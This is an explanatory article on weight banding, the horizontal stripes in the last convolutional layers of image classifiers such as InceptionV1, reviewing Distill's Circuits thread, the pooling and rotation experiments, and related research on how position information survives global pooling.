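# Weight banding and the unexplained findings of Distill's Circuits thread

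## What is weight banding, and how can one see it?

Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of many neural networks that classify images. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training. In most layers, they form a different picture for each neuron. In a banded layer, nearly all the pictures look alike, with weights that change from row to row but hardly change along a row. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss, Schubert et al., 2021), an article in the online machine learning journal Distill, is the main account of the pattern.

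The article belongs to the Circuits thread, a series in which, according to Distill, researchers set out to understand each of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, along with their connections. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) sets out the premise of this work, that a network's weights contain meaningful algorithms that a person can find. Most of the series concerns single neurons and circuits, which are small groups of neurons and the weights between them. Petrov's group called weight banding a "structural phenomenon" because it appears across a whole layer.

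### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. These networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. A picture typically enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue.

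Most of the layers are convolutional. In a convolutional layer each neuron has a filter, a small grid of weights that often measures 3 by 3 positions. The network lays the filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each input number by the weight at the same place, adds up the products and replaces a negative total by zero. It repeats this at every position. The totals form a new grid, a feature map, with high values wherever the input matches the filter. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

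f(i, j, k) = max(w_k · x(i, j), 0)

where x(i, j) is the patch centred on position (i, j) and w_k holds the weights of neuron k. The weights carry no i or j. A filter that matches a dog's ear therefore matches it in any corner of the photograph.

A layer has many neurons and so produces a stack of feature maps, called channels. Each filter in the next layer spans the whole stack and has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so a 3 by 3 filter over 512 channels has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. Activity in a channel at a given position raises the neuron's output if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. VGG19, a 19-layer network from Oxford, has filters of this size in its last layers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which introduced the network, uses 3 by 3 filters throughout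 and points out that this is the smallest size that can express left and right, up and down, and centre.

Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest number in each small block. VGG19 does this five times with 2-by-2 blocks, which reduces the maps from 224 positions a side to 7.

After the last convolution, the network has to turn a stack of maps into 1,000 scores, and designers have done this in two ways. The older way uses fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. In VGG19, the final maps hold 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, and the first fully connected layer connects each of them to each of 4,096 outputs. This layer has more than 100 million of the network's 144 million weights. It can also respond differently to the same feature at the top and bottom of the picture, because the two positions have separate weights.

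Lin and colleagues proposed the newer way, global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. They were worried about overfitting, where a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. Fully connected layers are prone to this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, their network had an error rate of 11.59% with a fully connected layer at the end, 10.88% when they also switched off random units during training, and 10.41% with global average pooling. They wrote that the averaging "sums out the spatial information", and they considered this an advantage because a shifted object then gives much the same result.

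InceptionV1, which Google entered in the 2014 ImageNet contest under the name GoogLeNet, adopted the idea. Its last module produces 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 50,176 numbers. Averaging each map reduces these to 1,024 numbers, which one further layer of weights turns into the scores. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that replacing fully connected layers with average pooling improved accuracy by about 0.6%. However, a map with one active cell in its top row has the same average as a map with an equally active cell in its bottom row, so the final layer receives the same number for both.

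### From 4,608 weights to nine pixels

Researchers have long displayed the filters in a network's first layer as tiny colour images, which is possible because those filters have three input channels, one each for red, green and blue. Deeper filters have dozens or hundreds of input channels, too many to show directly as colours. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) gets around this by reducing the input channels to three, so that these filters can also be shown in colour.

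The squeezing works as follows for a 3 by 3 filter over 512 channels. Write the weights of one neuron as a table W with nine rows, one for each position in the filter, and 512 columns, one for each input channel. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

W ≈ S × C

C has three rows and 512 columns. Each row is a factor, a fixed mix of the input channels. S has nine rows and three columns and gives the strength of each factor at each position. The picture uses only S. It shows the three strengths at each position as amounts of red, green and blue, so 4,608 weights become nine coloured pixels.

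Ordinary NMF requires non-negative numbers, but filters also have negative weights. *Visualizing Weights* recommends a "one-sided" version without defining it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), published in the same thread a week earlier, defines it as requiring the entries of C to be positive while allowing those of S to have either sign. Each factor is therefore a sum of channels, never a difference, and S is negative where those channels inhibit the neuron. The neurons in that article respond to a boundary between fine texture and smooth surface. Their weights reduce well to two factors, one of fine-texture channels and one of smoothness channels. The first excites and the second inhibits on one side of the filter, and the roles are reversed on the other. Petrov and colleagues write only "NMF" for their own pictures, but they refer to *Visualizing Weights* for the method, and its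 banded examples come from Petrov's experiments, so they presumably used the one-sided version.

Two more steps combine the pictures of individual neurons into a view of the whole layer. Because the factorization runs separately for each neuron, the order of its three factors is arbitrary, and the same pattern could appear as red above green in one neuron and blue above red in the next. Petrov's group used a heuristic to keep the colours consistent. They then sorted the neurons so that those with similar reduced forms are next to each other.

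Matching the factors and sorting the filters make a layer look tidier than it is, but they cannot create the stripes. Matching only changes which colour each factor gets, and sorting only changes the order of the filters, so neither alters the spatial pattern inside a filter. The same procedure also produces no stripes in most layers. Two neurons with the same red stripe do not necessarily take input from the same channels, because red can stand for a different combination of channels in each neuron. Three factors also give only a rough summary of a filter. A table with nine rows can need as many as nine factors, so the picture could miss differences between left and right that involve only weakly weighted channels.

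### What the pictures show

In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the coloured filters show stacks of horizontal stripes in neuron after neuron. Petrov and colleagues compare the layer to microscope slides of heart muscle, which has regular striation and is as easy to tell from other tissue as this layer is from an early layer of the same network. The stripes are not perfect, and in some filters the middle one has extra weight at its centre. No individual weight is unusual, so a list of the largest weights would not reveal the pattern, which lies entirely in how the weights are arranged and how many filters share that arrangement.

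Ludwig Schubert, one of the authors, found the stripes by accident and took them for a bug, a reasonable first guess given how different they look from the rest of the network. Michael Petrov then investigated systematically when they occur. *Visualizing Weights* had already used the name in February 2021, two months before the main article. It shows eight striped neurons from InceptionV1 as an example of what its colour method can reveal at a glance. It also places the pattern in "the last few layers" of networks with global average pooling, a slightly wider claim than the last layer alone.

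In InceptionV1, at most half of the final module's output can be banded. The module runs filters of several sizes side by side. According to the model's layer table, 512 of the module's 1,024 output channels come from filters that cover a single position, which is too small to contain a stripe. Another 384 come from 3 by 3 filters and 128 from 5 by 5 filters. The eight published examples are 5 by 5 filters. Each has 25 pixels and reads 48 channels, for a total of 1,200 weights.

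What a stripe means for a neuron is easiest to see in a made-up case. *Visualizing Weights* includes a neuron that responds to cars, with weights that favour windows above wheels. Take a much simplified version with two input channels, one for windows and one for wheels, and a 3 by 3 filter with perfect stripes:

| Row of the filter | Weight on windows (all three columns) | Weight on wheels (all three columns) |
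|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

One window in the top row and one wheel in the bottom row give 1 + 1 = 2, whichever columns they are in. If the car is upside down, the sum is −2, which the layer replaces with zero. With a striped filter, the neuron's output therefore depends on which part is above the other but not on their horizontal positions within the patch, even though a 3 by 3 filter is just large enough to separate left from right.

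If the whole car in the example moved from the bottom of the photograph to the top, the neuron would still reach 2, but at a different place in its feature map. The stripes therefore encode relative vertical position, the order of features from top to bottom. They don't directly encode absolute position, the height of a feature in the frame. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the network learns the stripes to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise remove. A filter at this depth can cover much of the scene, since a 5 by 5 filter on InceptionV1's final 7 by 7 grid spans five sevenths of the picture's height.

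### Which networks have the bands

*Weight Banding* compares the final convolutional layers of four well-known classifiers. Two of the classifiers are ResNet50, a 50-layer network from 2015, and AlexNet, the eight-layer network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition. The third column below follows the networks' original designs.

| Network | Layer examined | What comes after the last convolution | Bands |
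|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed 5b | Global average pooling, one fully connected layer | Yes |
| ResNet50 | block 4, unit 3 | Global average pooling, one fully connected layer | Yes |
| VGG19 | conv5 | Max pooling, three fully connected layers | Yes |
| AlexNet | conv5 | Max pooling, three fully connected layers | No |

Petrov and colleagues write that weight banding consistently forms in networks with global average pooling. They say AlexNet lacks banding because it has no pooling between its last convolution and its fully connected layers.

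The original designs fit this less well. VGG19 has no global average pooling. Simonyan and Zisserman end its convolutional part with a last round of 2 by 2 max pooling, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid of positions for the fully connected layers to use. AlexNet, as published in 2012, also has a max-pooling layer after its fifth and last convolution. The two networks therefore end in the same general way, yet of the two only VGG19 has stripes. They also differ in many other ways, including depth (AlexNet has five convolutional layers and VGG19 sixteen) and the size of their early filters. Four networks are too few, and too unlike one another, to show which difference matters, and Petrov's group went on to train their own networks, in which they could change one thing at a time.

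## What makes the bands appear or disappear?

The simplified network that Petrov's group built for the experiments in *Weight Banding* has six groups of convolutional layers, with a pooling layer between each group and the next. The pooling is of a type called L2, which replaces a small block of numbers with the square root of the sum of their squares, so large values count for more than they would in an average. The final convolutional layer, 5b, produces maps of 7 by 7 positions. That is the size one gets by halving a 224-pixel picture five times, once between each pair of neighbouring groups. Global average pooling then leaves 512 numbers, one per channel, and a fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 scores. (The group used TF-Slim, a Google software library whose models often add a "background" class to ImageNet's 1,000 categories.)

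The training was on the scale of a normal ImageNet classifier. The network went through all 1.2 million images 90 times, on eight graphics processors. It adjusted its weights after every 512 images for the first 30 passes and after every 1,024 for the remaining 60, or about 140,000 times in total. Design changes have to be made before training starts, so each variant needed its own run of this kind.

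Petrov and colleagues report that the unmodified network "reliably produces" bands in layer 5b, and usually in the two layers before it. The bands therefore don't depend on the side-by-side filters in InceptionV1 or on the shortcuts in ResNet50 that carry a layer's input around that layer.

### Turning the photographs on their side

To rule out a bug or an odd numerical effect, the group trained the network on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the bands came out vertical instead of horizontal.

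A convolutional network with square filters and square pooling blocks treats rows and columns alike, so if every training picture is turned on its side, the network should learn the same filters turned on their side. Code that mishandled rows or columns would break this symmetry and could leave the stripes horizontal whatever the pictures looked like. With correct code, the outcome was almost certain, and the group called the run a sanity check. The result is still informative because the architecture favours neither direction, so the preference for horizontal stripes has to come from ImageNet, where most photographs have the sky at the top and the ground at the bottom.

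The rotation explains the direction of the stripes, but not why a network has them or why they are concentrated at its end. The group looked to the pooling to explain both.

### Taking out the global average

In the next variant, the fully connected layer received all 49 positions of every channel instead of one average per channel, and the bands disappeared. Petrov and colleagues call this "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling after the last convolutions causes weight banding in common models.

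It helps to write out what changed. Let a_k(i, j) be the activity of channel k at row i and column j. With global average pooling, the score for category c is

score_c = Σ_k w_ck × (1/49) Σ_ij a_k(i, j)

with one weight w_ck for each pair of channel and category. (The constant that such layers usually add to each score makes no difference here.) Without pooling, it is

score_c = Σ_k Σ_ij v_ck(i, j) × a_k(i, j)

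with a separate weight for each position. The second formula contains the first as a special case, in which all 49 weights for a channel equal w_ck/49. The network without pooling could therefore have learned exactly what the original network learned, bands included. Training took it somewhere else.

A third variant lies between these two. It averages each row of the final maps, which preserves the height of a feature in the picture but discards its horizontal position. Each channel then has seven numbers and seven weights per category. The size of the last layer differs a great deal between the three designs:

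| Final stage | Weights in the last layer | Positions it can tell apart | Bands in 5b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling | 512 × 1,001 = 512,512 | None | Yes |
| Row averages | 7 × 512,512 = 3,587,584 | 7 rows | No, but clear bands in 5a |
| No pooling | 49 × 512,512 = 25,113,088 | All 49 | No |

The network without pooling has about 21 weights in its last layer for every training image, while the original has fewer than one. The group reports that the larger network also overfitted, so the bands could have disappeared for more than one reason. The group's explanation is that a classifier with access to every position no longer needs stripes to convey vertical order. Alternatively, the network may have fitted its training images largely through the 25 million weights in its last layer, which would have reduced the pressure on the convolutional layers to learn arrangements that generalize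 to new images. If so, well-regularized networks learn bands, and the bands would fade in any network that overfits badly enough, whether or not its classifier had access to positions.

Global average pooling also pushes each channel to respond to the same evidence at every position during training, because in the first formula, more activity in channel k raises the score for category c by the same amount at all 49 positions. Lin and colleagues wanted this effect. They called the method a "structural regularizer" and gave each category its own feature map, whose average went directly into the final calculation of probabilities, with no weights in between. Petrov's network constrains its channels less, since it has 512 channels for 1,001 outputs and a layer of weights between them, but there is still pressure on each channel to respond uniformly across positions, and removing the pooling also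 removes that pressure.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the choice of pooling decides whether 5b has bands in this network, but the reason is uncertain. Row averaging provides weak evidence that the extra weights are not the reason, because it removed the bands from 5b with a sevenfold increase in weights instead of a 49-fold one, and the group mention no overfitting in that run. Averaging each column instead would give a last layer of the same size but without information about height. If the bands stayed in that network, the number of weights could not explain their removal in the others.

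### The bands in layer 5a

With row averaging, Petrov's group unexpectedly found clear bands in layer 5a, the layer before 5b, much like those in 5b of the original network. The bands had at first seemed to be gone. If the network learns bands only because its final layer receives no information about height, giving that layer seven separate rows should make bands unnecessary in every layer.

Petrov and colleagues describe the banding as having reappeared in 5a, as if it had moved back a layer. But the original network usually has bands in the two layers before 5b, so changing the end of the network may have removed the bands from 5b and left 5a much as it was. Comparing 5a in both networks would show which happened, but the group compared the new 5a with the old 5b. In either case, the bands still have some use when the classifier has direct access to vertical position.

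Someone who looked only at the last layer would have concluded that row averaging eliminates weight banding. The other experiments could mislead in the same way. The group's pictures of the network without any pooling show only layer 5b, and those of the well-known networks they retrained later show one layer each. If stripes are missing from one of these pictures, they may simply end a layer earlier.

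### Changes that made no difference

The group also made other changes to the simplified network, and the bands survived all of them. This strengthens the case that pooling causes the bands, because if almost any change might remove them, their absence after one particular change would mean little.

Confidence in these results depends on how the group identified banding, which they did mostly by eye. *Weight Banding* sets no threshold for how uniform the rows of a filter must be, or for how many filters in a layer must have stripes. As a step towards measuring banding, the group converted the weights from the different experiments to a common scale, grouped similar filters into clusters, and built an interactive figure showing how the proportion and type of banding change between experiments. The text gives no numbers from this figure. The lack of measurements hardly matters for the simplified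 network, where the differences are plain to see. The article also doesn't give the number of training runs for each variant. The word "reliably" implies that the group trained the original design more than once, but each variant may have been trained only once. Two runs of the same design start from different random weights and end with different filters, so a weak effect seen once could be an accident.

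### Three well-known networks, trained again

To check that the results were not specific to their own design, the group trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch in three ways: unmodified, with rotated images, and without the pooling before the fully connected part. They examined the 5 by 5 filters in InceptionV1's final module and the last 3 by 3 layer of the other two. Rotating the images also rotated the bands in all three networks. The group judged that removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19.

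Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disagreed about ResNet50. In a summary of the article for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, he wrote that the bands seemed to remain without the pooling, though weaker. Shah was also judging by eye, from the same published pictures, and the disagreement can't be settled without an agreed measure. If the bands only weakened, pooling still affects them, but the result differs from that in the simplified network, where they disappeared completely. InceptionV1 would then be the only one of the three well-known networks in which the bands clearly disappeared.

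The retraining has the same problem with the number of weights, on a larger scale. Connecting all 49 positions to 1,000 categories takes about 50 million weights in InceptionV1, which has 1,024 channels at the end, up from 1 million. In ResNet50, which has 2,048, it takes about 100 million, up from 2 million. If overfitting removed the bands from the simplified network, it could also have removed them here, since the retrained networks had at least as much room to overfit.

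### The exception

VGG19 is the most awkward result for the pooling explanation, and it is unclear which version of the network Petrov and colleagues trained. They describe removing "the pooling operation before its set of fully connected layers", which fits the published design, where that operation is max pooling. But the picture's label reads "global average pooling layer removed", and the published VGG19 has no such layer. The label may be loosely worded, since all three retrained networks carry it, or the group may have trained a modified VGG19 that did have global average pooling.

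If the experiment used the published design, removing the max pooling left a grid of 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7, and increased the first fully connected layer from about 103 million weights to about 411 million. In that case, the experiment did not test global average pooling, because neither version of the network had any. Both versions still had bands, even though their fully connected layers could treat the top and bottom of the picture differently.

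The experiment with a modified VGG19 ran the intended test. The network passed the values at each position to its fully connected layers, instead of the 512 averages that the normal version would have passed. This failed to remove the bands, which looked much as before.

Under either possibility, at least one VGG19 with no global average pooling, and with fully connected layers that could use position information, had bands. Global average pooling is therefore not necessary for weight banding. It may still be sufficient in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The simplified network, InceptionV1 and ResNet50 all had bands in their normal form, but three designs are a small sample for a general rule.

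VGG19 is also a problem for the overfitting explanation, because a fully connected layer with at least 100 million weights did not remove its stripes. Dropout might explain this. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their network with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. If Petrov's group kept it, VGG19 may have overfitted less than the simplified network did without its pooling. The group reports neither the dropout setting nor the accuracy of the retrained networks.

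### AlexNet as a witness

The group's other evidence for the role of pooling comes from AlexNet, which has no bands. They found that the weights of its first fully connected layer vary strongly with vertical position in the picture. AlexNet thus stores information about vertical position in this layer rather than in bands, as one would expect if that information helps classify photographs and a network stores it wherever the design allows. The group give no matching figure for horizontal position, so the observation does not establish that AlexNet's weights depend more on vertical position than on horizontal position.

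The max pooling before this layer in the published AlexNet changes little. It shrinks the maps from 13 by 13 positions to 6 by 6, according to a layer list from a Georgia Tech course. This blurs positions slightly, but each of the remaining 36 has its own weights in the next layer, so AlexNet's fully connected layers can still distinguish high positions from low ones. The published VGG19, which has bands, can also do this with its 49 positions.

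AlexNet is weak evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation. The same course notes list dropout and heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) as methods its designers used. Both limit overfitting, yet AlexNet has no stripes. It might never have formed them under any kind of pooling. The reach of the final filters doesn't obviously explain this, since a 3 by 3 filter covers 3 of 13 rows in AlexNet and 3 of 14 in VGG19. Depth is a better candidate. VGG19's last convolution comes after many more layers than AlexNet's, so the features each can arrange vertically are probably very different.

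## Do the bands carry vertical position through pooling?

The pooling experiments show when bands form, but not what they do for the network. Petrov and colleagues suggest that banding is "a learned way to preserve spatial information" that pooling would otherwise destroy. They don't test this directly, since they measure neither what information about a picture's layout remains in the averaged channels nor whether the final layer uses it.

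### How order can survive an average

A filter placed before an average can preserve the layout of a picture. For example, suppose a picture is a column of four cells, numbered from the top, with two channels, one for sky and one for grass. In an upright landscape, sky = (1, 1, 0, 0) and grass = (0, 0, 1, 1). Turning the picture upside down swaps these values. Without the filter, both channels average 0.5 either way, so a classifier that receives only these averages can't tell the pictures apart.

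Now add a neuron that responds to sky one cell above its position and grass one cell below:

h(i) = max(0, sky(i − 1) + grass(i + 1) − 1)

Cells beyond the ends of the column count as zero. Because of the −1, the neuron is active only where it finds both features.

| Cell | Sky, upright | Grass, upright | Neuron, upright | Sky, upside down | Grass, upside down | Neuron, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
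| 1 (top) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (bottom) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |

The neuron averages 0.5 for the upright picture and 0 for the other. Its average doesn't show where it was active, but any activity means there was sky above grass.

This depends on replacing negative totals by zero. Without that step, and leaving the edges aside, the neuron's average would be

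mean(sky) + mean(grass) − 1

which is the same for both pictures. To take the edges out of the comparison, add an empty cell at each end of the column. The neuron without the cut-off then averages −1/3 either way up, while the neuron with it averages 1/3 upright and 0 upside down.

In a two-dimensional filter, the same neuron is banded if its weights are constant along each row, as in the earlier example of windows and wheels. Stripes can therefore do what the hypothesis requires, but so can any filter that compares rows, including one with plenty of horizontal detail. Two further assumptions would help explain why nearly all the filters in one layer are striped. First, the last convolution is the last layer that can compare rows before the average, so many of its neurons do this. Second, recording left-right order is of little use, because a mirrored photograph of a car still looks ordinary,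 while upside-down cars are rare. The second assumption fits the finding that the bands turned vertical when the training images were rotated. The first is harder to reconcile with VGG19 and with the bands in layer 5a of the row-averaging network, since later layers in both networks could still compare rows.

### Another route, through the edges

Kayhan and van Gemert showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) that networks can also use the edges of the image to carry vertical position through pooling. The edges give the network absolute position, whereas the sky-and-grass neuron mainly detects relative position.

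The effect comes from padding, the values (usually zeros) that a network adds beyond the border so that a filter can be centred on the outermost cells. In the four-cell column, a neuron that reads only the cell above it has an average of 0.25 if the feature is in any of the top three cells. If the feature is in the bottom cell, the average is 0, because the neuron has no position further down from which to read it. The average therefore distinguishes the bottom cell from the rest.

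Kayhan and van Gemert placed identical image patches in the top left or bottom right corner of a picture. A network with one convolutional layer and a single 5 by 5 filter told the two positions apart perfectly, even though global max pooling followed the filter. In deeper networks, the effect reaches further from the edge. When the researchers added black borders of increasing width, a ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet50, could still tell the positions apart with the patches 128 pixels from the border. Every pixel in a standard 224-pixel ImageNet picture is within 112 pixels of an edge. Filters trained on ImageNet also distinguished the positions further from the border than random filters did.

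Their second experiment also bears on relative order. A network with four convolutional layers followed by global max pooling had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one on a black background. In the training pictures, pairs with red on the left were in the upper part and pairs with green on the left were in the lower part, so the network could answer correctly from height alone. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it.

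| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same heights as in training | Accuracy, heights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding (values from the opposite edge) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full zero padding (every weight passes over every pixel) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary padding, the network relied on height and largely ignored the order of the blocks. With circular or full padding, height no longer affected the score, and the network still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that relative order can survive global pooling, though the order here was horizontal and the network used max pooling instead of average pooling.

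*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) argues that the network in this test still had access to the absolute positions of the blocks. If so, it could have scored well partly by detecting that the red block was near the left edge, without comparing its position with the green block's.

Edges matter especially in the layer where InceptionV1 has its bands. A 5 by 5 filter extends into the padding at 40 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 map, and the filter's top row never reads the bottom two rows of the map. A banded neuron's average can therefore depend on a feature's height in the frame as well as on what lies above or below the feature. Zero padding also gives networks a source of vertical information that doesn't require stripes, so the need to preserve such information can't by itself explain why stripes form.

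### Position in the averaged channels

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of what survives global average pooling. The researchers placed a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained networks to identify the cell. Their first design, GAPNet, is a ResNet-18 without its fully connected layer. Its last convolution has one output channel for each cell, and the network's answer is the cell whose channel has the highest average. If averaging removed all information about position, GAPNet could only guess, but it scored 100% on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7.

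The second design, PermuteNet, keeps the final layer of weights but shuffles the averaged channels before they reach it. The shuffle presumably changes during training, since the final layer could adapt to a fixed shuffle. With zero padding, PermuteNet's accuracy was 78.8% on the smallest grid, 37.8% on the middle one and 21.4% on the largest. Guessing on the largest grid would give about 2%. Two other kinds of padding gave similar results.

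Islam and colleagues conclude that networks store position by which channels are active, with one channel active for features at the top left, another for features at the bottom right, and so on. The sky-and-grass neuron works the same way, as a channel for a particular vertical order.

They also conclude that recognising the object depends much less on the order of the channels. On the largest grid, GAPNet recognised the object 82.1% of the time and PermuteNet 69.9%. The contrast with location is weaker than it looks, because there were always ten kinds of object, while the number of locations rose from 9 to 49. With nine locations, PermuteNet identified the location more accurately (78.8%) than the object (73.6%). Part of the steep fall in its location accuracy on larger grids may be due to the larger number of possible answers.

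GAPNet's perfect score shows that a network can learn position when that is its whole task, but for weight banding it matters more whether ordinary classifiers keep this information. To test this, the group froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a small readout to name the cell, using a layer of 1 by 1 filters followed by an average. Both steps are linear, so this is equivalent to reading the location from the averaged channels directly. The readout recovered location information, but not when the channels were shuffled. The channel averages of a normal ImageNet classifier therefore contain position information even though the network was never trained to report it, at least for small pictures on a black background.

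To find out whether networks use this information, the group tested DeepLabv3-ResNet-50, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared each channel's average for a picture with its average for the mirror image, and ranked the 2,048 channels by the size of the difference. Then they set the highest-ranked channels to zero and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. The intact network's overlap was 74.0%.

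| Channels set to zero | Position channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Removing position channels did more damage than removing an average channel, so the network relies on them more. Some channels were specific to one side of the picture, and removing the left-side channels harmed the left half more than removing the right-side channels did.

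These results make the banding hypothesis more plausible, because they show that layout can pass through a global average and that a network can depend on it, but they don't show that the bands carry it. Islam and colleagues study only absolute position and treat relative position as a separate line of research. They ranked the channels in the street-scene network by left-right differences, which a striped filter barely responds to. That network also labels particular pixels, so it depends on position in a way that a classifier doesn't. Islam and colleagues did not examine whether any of the filters had bands, so the channels that reveal location in the frozen ResNet-18 could be striped or could depend entirely on edge effects.

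### From looking at stripes to measuring them

A measure of banding would make the link easier to test, and later work on filter shapes comes close to providing one. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) separated the spatial patterns in filters from the way filters mix channels. For every pair of positions in the filter, they multiplied the two weights and averaged the product over all input channels and neurons in the layer. From the resulting table, they extracted the spatial patterns (eigenvectors) that account for most of the variation. In VGG-type networks, much the same few patterns appeared in every layer after the first, across filter sizes and datasets, and even with random training labels. The layers differed mainly in the strength of each pattern.

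Guth and Ménard don't discuss bands, but the same approach gives a simple score for them. Take the 3 by 3 grid of weights between one input channel and one neuron. Let m be the mean of the whole grid and m_r the mean of row r. Summing over all such grids in a layer, the score is

B = Σ 3 × Σ_r (m_r − m)² / Σ w²

where the bottom sum runs over every squared weight. B is the share of the squared weights that comes from differences between rows. Independent random weights with a mean of zero give about 2/9, and the windows-above-wheels filter described earlier gives 1. The same formula with columns in place of rows should give a low value in a layer with horizontal bands, and rotating the training images should exchange the two scores. The raw material for a survey already exists. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) is a public collection of more than 1.4 billion filters from hundreds of trained networks.

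Averaging a layer's filters can hide the bands. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) averaged all the filters in each layer into one small grid and scored how little it changes when rotated or reflected. In the inner layers of most ImageNet classifiers they examined, this mean grid was close to symmetric about its centre. A layer whose bands distinguish up from down could still have a perfectly symmetric mean, because stripes can cancel in the average. In the windows-above-wheels filter, for example, the weights on wheels are the exact opposite of those on windows, so their mean is zero everywhere. Alsallakh and colleagues cite the banding article only as an example of visualizing weights and don't look for bands.

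As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the banding experiments, a direct test of the hypothesis or a competing explanation. No one appears to have published an account of banding in networks with attention pooling either. Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the positions and calculates the weights from the picture. Some versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, combine it with convolutional layers. Petrov and colleagues ended their article with a list of follow-up experiments that they had discussed but not run.

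### Are the bands good or bad?

*Weight Banding* leaves open whether the bands are "good" or "bad" for a network. In the bands' favour, it argues that the rotation experiment shows they come from the dataset and encode useful information. But it also suggests that if spatial information could pass through the network more efficiently, channels might be able to represent relationships between features without also tracking positions. The paper makes no recommendation, though it suggests that links like this between a network's design and its weights could eventually inform how networks are designed.

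The argument in favour goes a little beyond the evidence. The rotation shows where the bands get their direction, but it doesn't show that the network would classify worse without them. The group give no accuracy figures for networks with and without bands, and overfitting would make such a comparison hard to interpret.

Research on absolute position gives some idea of how much tracking position can hurt a network's performance. Kayhan and van Gemert tested full padding, which makes absolute position harder to use. It raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% when they trained on only 50 images per ImageNet category, but the advantage mostly disappeared with large amounts of training data. Islam and colleagues trained networks to produce similar channel averages for shifted crops of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the share of pictures that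 kept their predicted category after a small shift rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, while accuracy stayed at 72.6%. Accuracy fell by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and rose from 69.7% to 70.1% on ImageNet.

Classifiers can evidently lose some of their sensitivity to absolute position with little or no loss in performance, and those trained on few images may even perform better. This may not be true of relative vertical position, because a network can ignore where an object is and still use the arrangement of its parts to recognise it.

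## What else did the Circuits thread leave open, and why did so little follow?

*Weight Banding* was the ninth and last article in the Circuits thread. Distill set up the thread in March 2020 as an experiment in publishing short, early-stage articles on one narrow topic, with commentary from experts in nearby fields. Anyone could join an open chat channel to suggest an article or ask for a small project, and the existing authors decided what to include. Distill called the thread a "living document" and promised more articles.

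Several planned pieces never appeared. The thread's contents page calls the article on curve detectors (neurons that respond to curved lines) the first of three, but lists only one of the other two. *Zoom In* announced a detailed study of how InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads facing left and right, in which the researchers would edit the weights to test their account. That study isn't listed either.

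### Structures larger than a circuit

The group came to see the thread's focus on single neurons and small circuits as a weakness. In *Branch Specialization*, published three days before the banding article, Voss and colleagues (2021) compare the earlier work to studying tiny veins and ask whether a network also has anything like a heart. They list weight banding, branch specialization and equivariance as candidates for such "structural phenomena".

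Equivariance is the best understood of the three. A network learns many copies of one feature, such as curve detectors for every orientation, and the weights that build each copy are rotated to match the curve it detects. The reason is fairly clear, since photographs contain curves at every angle. Branch specialization, like weight banding, is easy to see but only partly explained.

Voss's group credit Brice Ménard with pushing them to look for larger structures. Ménard later did a similar search with Guth in the 2024 study of filter shapes.

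### Branches that specialize

In some networks, layers divide into parallel branches that don't receive each other's output until they rejoin. AlexNet had two branches because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. They noticed that black-and-white edge filters had formed in one branch of the first layer and colour filters in the other. Voss and colleagues found similar sorting deeper in InceptionV1, whose modules have four branches each. The sorting was clearest in the smallest branch, which has 5 by 5 filters.

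| Layer of InceptionV1 | Neurons in the 5 by 5 branch | Features found only in that branch | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | All 9 detectors of colour versus black and white | Below 1 in 10^8 |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | All 30 curve-related features | Below 1 in 10^20 |

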